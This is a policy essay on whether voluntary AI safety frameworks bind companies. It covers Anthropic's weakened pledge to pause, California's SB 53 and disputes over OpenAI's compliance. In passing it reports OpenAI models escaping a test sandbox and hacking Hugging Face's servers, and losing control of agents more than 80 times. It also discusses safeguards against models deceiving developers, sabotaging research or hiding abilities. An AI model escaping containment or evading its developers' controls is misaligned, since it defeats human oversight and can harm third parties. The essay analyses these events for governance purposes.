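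SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, used every public document a company had issued, so its results are not comparable with these scores. The text was revised in 2026, but the leading score is still for Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Responsible Care

None of these studies shows whether a voluntary pledge makes anyone safer. Evidence from the chemical industry is better because researchers could measure what its factories released.

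In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. A few years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care, partly to win back public trust. Members had to accept principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In the programme's early years, members reported their own progress, outside checks were not compulsory, and the association did not expel companies that fell behind.

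Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government every year, whether or not they belong to any programme. King and Lenox could therefore follow members and non-members over the same years. They used the reports up to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with those typical of its size and line of business.

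King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to join. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

One objection is that members differed from non-members before they joined. Companies that found it hard to cut pollution may have most needed the good reputation that membership offered, in which case the programme did not cause their slower progress. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining. They still found that plants owned by participating companies had about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-participants.

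The same two economists also estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of an industrial accident by more than two-thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. That would explain why the same codes, with the same lack of sanctions, might work for accidents and fail for pollution, though the studies do not prove it.

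If the explanation is right, developers will probably guard their model weights fairly well whatever commitments they publish, because they would suffer heavy losses from theft themselves. A voluntary pledge would have the least effect where the harm falls on other people, such as when a model helps someone make a pathogen. The comparison with chemical companies is limited because those companies dealt with familiar poisons and could measure their emissions, and AI has no equivalent of the toxic-release reports. To repeat King and Lenox's test, researchers would need incident records from both signatories and non-signatories that use the same definition of an incident and start before the pledges.

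## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. The promise was still in the May 2025 version, which SaferAI scored highest among the safety frameworks it rated. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with a much narrower one. The company keeps old versions of the policy online with a changelog, so outsiders can see how the wording changed.

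### The original promise

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its Claude 2 model at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level had security measures that Anthropic would complete before training a model at that level, and further measures before releasing it.

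Anthropic (2023) wrote that this scheme committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply. It would test for danger every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as extra processing power. The tests were meant to trigger early, with a sixfold margin. If a model triggered one before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the danger was real, training would not resume until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the level, executives would decide whether to delete it.

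Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause". This was one of the document's more practical promises, since a company whose budget assumes uninterrupted releases will find it very hard to stop.

Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, but only in consultation with governments. One example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Ordinary competition did not justify an exception. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that another company's model might pose a catastrophic risk, but wrote that this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It said it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom.

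Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect in October 2024. It kept the promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but gave the company more ways to avoid a full stop. If the safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve quicker substitutes that gave the same level of assurance. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until it met the security standard. Anthropic replaced its promise about finances with promises to rehearse a pause and to warn people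 inside the company that one might happen.

Anthropic loosened its testing rules. It extended the testing interval from three months to six. It dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance and instead required staff to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was far enough from a threshold.

At the same time, Anthropic published a list of its failures to meet version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late, swapped some test tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had made its models much riskier. Few companies volunteer such a list. But the new version relaxed the rules on timing and on the margin, so two of the four lapses would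 not have violated it.

Anthropic made two more changes in the spring of 2025, shortly before it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May. On 31 March it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop theft by employees who could get access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could get such access and that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards. That may be right, but meeting the standard is weaker evidence of Anthropic's restraint because the company had narrowed it that same month.

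The most important change for the promise to pause was a clause in a footnote to version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival that lacked them had passed a dangerous threshold or was about to. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The 2023 footnote had ruled out much the same reasoning. The changelog entries for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 describe many smaller revisions but not this one.

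### What version 3.0 requires

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February and reviewed what had and had not worked. It said the policy had pushed its staff to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

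Anthropic had also expected governments to step in as the danger became clearer, but US federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. RAND, an American research institute, has a scale of security levels for model weights and describes the level meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

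The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two are close for models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known kind of biological weapon. For these models, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or stronger ones, and it expects to meet its recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic's own plan and its recommendation for developers differ much more for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and get better at finding weaknesses than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and that even a leading state or malicious insiders,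 including the chief executive, could not cause one by using or stealing it. Anthropic will not promise to meet this standard on its own.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company describes these as public goals, not "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two of the goals, by launching the security projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Launching projects is much easier than finishing them, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones for the work itself.

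Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all of Anthropic's publicly released models and some internal ones. In them, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, explain why the benefits justify it, and record where its practice has departed from the previous report. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others would create the danger anyway, it needs approval for the report from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

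Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Version 3.0 defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. They see almost everything, have 30 days to comment, and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

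Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now keeps only a limited duty to pause, set out in an appendix on competitors. It requires a delay in two situations, both involving a highly capable model. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it has a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such a case, it must match their precautions before going on. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but need not delay.

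These rules don't cover the situation that most worries people who fear a race, in which Anthropic is level with a careless rival. They also don't cover cases where Anthropic cannot tell how close or how careful its rivals are, which it expects to happen often.

| Question | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards are not ready? | Use equally strong substitutes, or withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equal or stronger models until security is adequate | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its rivals are demonstrably careful; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
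| What if a rival is careless? | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and argue for regulation | No duty to delay; the board and the trust must approve if the comparison is important to the decision |
| How strong must safeguards be? | Strong enough to bring the risk from Anthropic's models down to an acceptable level | At least the measures in Anthropic's own plan; the full case for safety is a recommendation to the industry |
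| What does the public see? | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when a model comes out | A Risk Report every three to six months, with a notice of each redaction |
| Who outside checks? | A yearly review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | The same, plus a review of the substance if both conditions apply or the trust asks |
| Who can change the policy? | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, after consulting the trust |

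### Revisions from April to July 2026

Version 3.1, in April, added the sentence about strongly considering a pause in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic said it had always been free to pause and was only making this clearer. Outsiders cannot hold the company to a freedom to pause, but the added sentence does make clear that the appendix is not a complete list of when Anthropic would do so.

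Later that month, version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers. This strengthened the policy, because someone other than management could now ask for a check before a model became highly capable.

In May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3. The April version covered AI that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The damage now need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The new threshold requires less harm but apparently more ability, so it is hard to say whether it is stricter.

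Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It requires the company to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report, at least in general terms. But it no longer requires the complete report to go to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. It also allows a report to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and allows different reviewers to examine different parts.

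The July version also changed the definition of a highly capable model again. In the April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to cross the threshold was for AI to make progress twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Since July, progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much.

Suppose the fastest sustained rate was a ninefold gain in a year, a figure Anthropic uses as an illustration, and that human researchers alone would now manage only a threefold gain, but AI tools bring the total back up to nine. The April test would count this as a doubling, because two years of threefold gains now take one year. The July test requires an 81-fold gain in a year, equal to two years of ninefold gains. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect a runaway acceleration, not AI that merely offsets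 a slowdown. That distinction is fair, but the threshold also triggers the compulsory outside review and the remaining duties to delay, so these now come later than they would have under the April wording.

### Would a pause by one company help?

Anthropic's main argument is that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The careful company also loses its place at the frontier, and with it the ability to do useful safety research and influence policy. A pause by one company could therefore make the world more dangerous. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

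The argument is strongest for misuse. If an equally capable model without safeguards is freely available, attackers will choose it, so Anthropic protects few people by withholding a model that has safeguards.

The argument against pausing alone is weaker for the danger that a company's own AI escapes control or sabotages its work, because Anthropic's system is no safer when another company's is dangerous too. Suppose that two developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing such a catastrophe, for a combined risk of almost 4%. If one pauses, the risk falls to 2%. The pause would do more harm than good only if it roughly doubled the other developer's risk.

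If Anthropic paused, a rival might hire its idle researchers, win its customers and grow bolder. A pause could also slow rivals down, since followers often copy the leader's methods and would have less to copy and less reason to hurry. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on how long the pause lasts. Anthropic would lose little of its influence in a few weeks, but it could lose nearly all of it by waiting for security that RAND considers currently impossible.

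A pause would also have some value as a signal. Anthropic says its uncertainty about the thresholds left it with a weak case when it tried to persuade others to act. A company that gave up revenue because it could not rule out a danger would be harder to dismiss than one that published its doubts and released the model anyway.

### The same argument in 2023

Almost all of this was available when Anthropic wrote version 1.0. It already had rivals that had made no comparable promise, and total risk depended on all the companies. Anthropic considered and rejected the excuse that others were dangerous too. According to its 2026 announcement, it also recognised from the start that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone.

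Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time it reached the higher levels, but they largely had not. It also learned how hard it is to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. These are good reasons for a company to reconsider its plans. But Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if the safeguards proved too hard. The lack of outside help made a pause more likely, and Anthropic changed the promise before it could take effect.

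When a company can amend its own promise, outsiders can rely on the promise only while keeping it is less of a burden to the company than changing it. Anthropic kept its promise to introduce ASL-3 safeguards, at what it calls reasonable costs to the company. The policy seems to have worked as intended in that case, by making safeguards a condition of launching a product. A long pause at a higher level would have been a far greater burden. Outsiders can expect a company to accept some burden to keep such a promise, but they can't know in advance how much.

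The procedure for amending the policy does little to deter Anthropic from changing its promise. Under every version, the board approves changes after consulting the trust, which cannot veto them. The current text allows Anthropic to publish an amendment on the day it takes effect. Requiring six months' notice of any weakening, or the trust's consent to it, would make the promise harder to change but still allow Anthropic to correct a mistake.

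### Critics and defenders

The critics' best evidence is how Anthropic used the promise. The company told a government that the commitment to pause was the policy's most notable feature. Some employees, customers and officials may well have trusted Anthropic more because of it, and they cannot undo decisions they based on that trust.

The timing of the rewrite also looks bad. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. It had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. The comparable threshold in version 3.0 was far higher. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, call this kind of change "moving the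 goalposts".

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, answered some of this in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected people to be upset about the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses had his crew do to him so that he could not follow the Sirens. He granted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself in this way. But he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

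Karnofsky is right that the policy could always be revised. His claim about the warning fits version 2.2 well but version 1.0 poorly. In 2023 Anthropic wrote of an emergency caused by something like a rogue state, and it refused to let other companies' dangerous models justify its own. A careful reader in 2023 had good reason to think that commercial competition would not be enough to release Anthropic from its promise to pause.

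Another defence is that changing a promise openly is more honest than quietly breaking it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It adds that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic implements the new version and how other companies react. Their reaction could matter a good deal, because GovAI counts 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first.

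Anthropic could also have escaped its promise less visibly. It had left ASL-4 and ASL-5 largely undefined, and it says it could have defined them so that compliance was easy. The promise to pause would then have stayed in the policy but meant very little. Anthropic instead rewrote the policy, which exposed it to avoidable criticism, and gave its reasons. xAI gave none when it removed the thresholds from its own framework.

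Anthropic's honesty about the change is only a partial defence. Its announcement explains the reasons for version 3.0 at length but never uses the word "pause", so a reader who wants to know what happened to the best-known promise of 2023 has to compare the policies. Being open about a change mainly helps people decide how far to rely on the new promise, and does not make up for what others lost by relying on the old one.

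Anthropic could still pause its work, though critics sometimes treat the loss of the promise as proof that it never will. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work in the summer of 2026 after incidents involving their AI agents. But a company that pauses by choice can also choose when to resume, and outsiders cannot hold it to a standard it did not announce beforehand.

### Clauses about rivals at other companies

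OpenAI made its safeguards depend on competitors before Anthropic did. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

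OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix rest on the same reasoning but treat uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI's ordinary requirements still apply if it cannot establish what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay if it cannot establish that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful. Since companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models, OpenAI's clause is stricter on this point, although OpenAI also decides for itself whether its conditions apply.

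The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic adopted a similar division a year later. But Google DeepMind had never made the pause a selling point, so it had less to retract.

Meta's promise to stop covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it doesn't apply if a rival's model already enables the same one. Meta could then continue without invoking an exception or announcing a change. OpenAI's clause is better in this respect because it at least requires an announcement.

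Anthropic hopes the commitments in its appendix will help avoid a race to the bottom. The commitments can do this only if companies show one another that they are being careful, which requires evidence that outsiders can check.

### What the Risk Reports let outsiders check

Anthropic published its first Risk Report together with version 3.0. It had practised with two narrower reports, one in May 2025 on its ASL-3 safeguards and one earlier in February 2026 on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic says it was already disclosing its redactions before version 3.4 required it to.

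The February report did not require an outside review. Anthropic said at the time that its models did not yet require one, and that it was running pilots to prepare.

Even without a review, outsiders can check more than they could under version 2.2, when they received summaries as models came out. They can now see whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from the evidence it cites, and whether it admits to falling short of its own recommendations for the industry. They can also compare one report with the next, since Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards it describes or report the deviation. Anthropic may also find some risks harder to defend internally because it has to explain twice a year why they are worth taking.

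Outsiders still cannot see the redacted passages or the test data behind the conclusions, and they cannot check whether the safeguards work as described. The 200 or more employees who receive the complete report are better placed to notice a misleading omission. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. But many presumably own shares in the company, which would disqualify them as outside reviewers under the policy's rules.

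The two conditions for a compulsory review also leave a gap. A heavily redacted report would need no review if the model it covered could not speed up AI research, even if that model could be very dangerous in the hands of a terrorist. A report on a highly capable model would also need no review if Anthropic's executives, board and trust all considered the redactions minor, although the company's separate plan for such models promises a review by at least one disinterested expert. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to close this gap by requesting a review of any report, but it may agree to a private one, whose findings the public would not see.

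## California's SB 53, which makes a published safety framework binding

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Before then, no California official could fine a company merely for breaking its own framework. A company can still rewrite its framework whenever it likes, but the state's attorney general can now sue it for ignoring the version it has adopted.

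In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill by state senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 follows their report. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the new bill a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it further before Newsom signed it in September 2025.

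### Who the law covers and what they must publish

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces as signed, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

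The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that a chatbot does to its users one at a time, even if it harms more than 50 people in total.

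A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its own models inside the company. The legislature did not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. A company could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by describing an approach that seldom uses them.

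The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The statute does not require advance notice, so a developer could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule, and tell the public a few weeks later.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, but the public does not see these summaries.

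### False statements and the good-faith exception

SB 53 bans any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so the exemption may not cover a claim that an executive sincerely believed but never checked.

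The exception covers only statements. If a company honestly misreads its own framework and skips a required safeguard, it may have a defence for telling the public it complied, but it has still failed to comply with the framework.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for large developers only. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish release reports, though shorter ones, and avoid false statements, but the section sets no fine if they don't.

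OpenAI, with annualised revenue above $40 billion, takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Penalties could total much more than $1 million if a court counted many violations, but the statute does not specify how to count them.

### Incidents that a company must report

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

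- tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The reports are confidential. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without company names.

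In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed the attack itself. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that under these definitions OpenAI did not have to report it, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was not catastrophic. The article adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

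That last point is less certain. The exclusion covers tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer, whereas OpenAI's test measured skill at hacking. A prosecutor could argue that the models' escape was an unprovoked attempt to get around OpenAI's controls. But the prosecutor would also have to show that the models used deceptive techniques and that catastrophic risk materially increased, and OpenAI could dispute both.

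Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was calling the gap a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that the company had earlier opposed the law. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed Europe's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. California accepted only a small part of this idea, allowing the Office of Emergency Services to let companies follow an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents.

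### What legal force changes

SB 53 would have required more of developers in several of the episodes from before 2026. A large developer that removed its capability thresholds, as xAI did, would now have to publish a justification. Google would have needed to publish a report on the day it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, unless it could show that the "experimental" release was mainly for evaluating the model, which the law does not count as deployment.

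The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents as part of their job, and who therefore know whether a company is keeping its commitments. They may report a violation to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for complaints, with monthly updates on each one. When a company redacts a published document, it must describe the redaction and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

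SB 53 does not make every safety promise binding. It requires a company to comply with its framework, but not with pledges made only elsewhere, such as OpenAI's computing pledge, which was in a blog post. A company that falsely claimed to have kept such a pledge might still break the ban on misleading statements, if a court agreed that the pledge was part of how the company managed catastrophic risk.

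### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic now publishes two safety policies. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the new document as its framework for complying with SB 53 and other regulation. It calls the older policy voluntary and says that policy reflects its view of what best practices should be, even where that differs from the law.

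| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Anthropic's chosen framework for SB 53 | Voluntary |
| Risks | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated AI research |
| Other contents | A tiered system for evaluating models, an approach to safeguards, protection of weights, response to incidents | Risk Reports, a power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review, a duty to delay in two situations |

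Anthropic's enforceable document covers a wider range of dangers than its voluntary policy. But in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, calls it "significantly thinner" and says it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If she is right, the attorney general could penalise Anthropic for skipping a required evaluation, but not for releasing a model that did badly on one. Anthropic's firmest promises, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, are in the voluntary policy.

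Gallagher concludes that Anthropic, having endorsed SB 53, treated the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments". Anthropic can reasonably answer that a policy trying to work out what the whole industry should do needs room for ambition and mistakes. If every sentence were enforceable, the company's lawyers would remove the most interesting ones, and outsiders would learn less about what Anthropic thinks. Still, a reader who admires the voluntary policy and hears that Anthropic is legally bound by its safety framework could easily assume they are the same document.

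If SB 53 had covered the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026. The law would have required it only to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, and Anthropic published both immediately.

The voluntary policy may also be less separate from the SB 53 framework than Anthropic intends. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The voluntary policy seems to fit that definition too, so the attorney general could argue that Anthropic must comply with both. Anthropic would presumably reply that the law requires only one framework and that it has said which one. However a court ruled, the ban on false statements would still apply to everything Anthropic tells the public about managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic might be legally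 free to break a promise in the voluntary policy, but it would violate the law if it then claimed in a Risk Report to have kept that promise.

Gallagher's article, from the spring of 2026, names one framework each for OpenAI, Google and xAI, and describes two documents only at Anthropic. Since May, OpenAI has also had two documents, the Frontier Governance Framework on regulation and the Preparedness Framework on its own thresholds.

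### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex's "high" rating was enough to trigger this requirement and that OpenAI had not put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had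 not shown this ability.

OpenAI set out that condition in the safety report it published with the model. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the report clarified what it had meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other commentators on AI safety, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, reached the same view. She adds that OpenAI describes itself in the report's introduction as "activating associated safeguards" but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

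OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But it makes the safeguards depend on a measurement that OpenAI admits it cannot make definitively. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A cautious framework would have a company assume that a model has crossed a threshold when it doesn't know, and OpenAI assumed the opposite.

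A court would have to start with what the framework required on the day of release. If the text was clear, OpenAI's later explanation of its intent would carry less weight. The company could perhaps argue that the safety report was itself a published modification with a justification, but this would be hard to reconcile with its claim to have been clarifying the existing rule. The good-faith exception would not excuse a breach of the framework. It might protect OpenAI's statement to Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance", and the framework's ambiguity would help OpenAI make that case.

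Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, but must follow it and describe it honestly. This also makes the allegation important, because if the attorney general can't establish a breach even when a company has written the rule, rated the model and published its reasoning, the duty to comply will rarely lead to a penalty.

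In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### What the attorney general has done since

Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated OpenAI later in the year, but over different conduct. In September he announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he then served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

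California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

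The older laws may suit the case better. They do not require a catastrophic risk, and they let the state ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away profits, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties. The fines in the case look small, and a court order to change testing would matter far more to OpenAI. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these episodes as one violation each by both named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, though the court could count violations differently.

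The first big state lawsuit over the safety of a frontier developer's testing came in the year SB 53 took effect, and Bonta based it mainly on older laws.

### The reward for vague writing

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because it holds them to whatever they write in their frameworks. A company that promises outside testing before every release breaks its framework if testing runs late and it releases the model anyway. It could avoid that risk by promising only to "consider" outside testing, a commitment it could hardly break.

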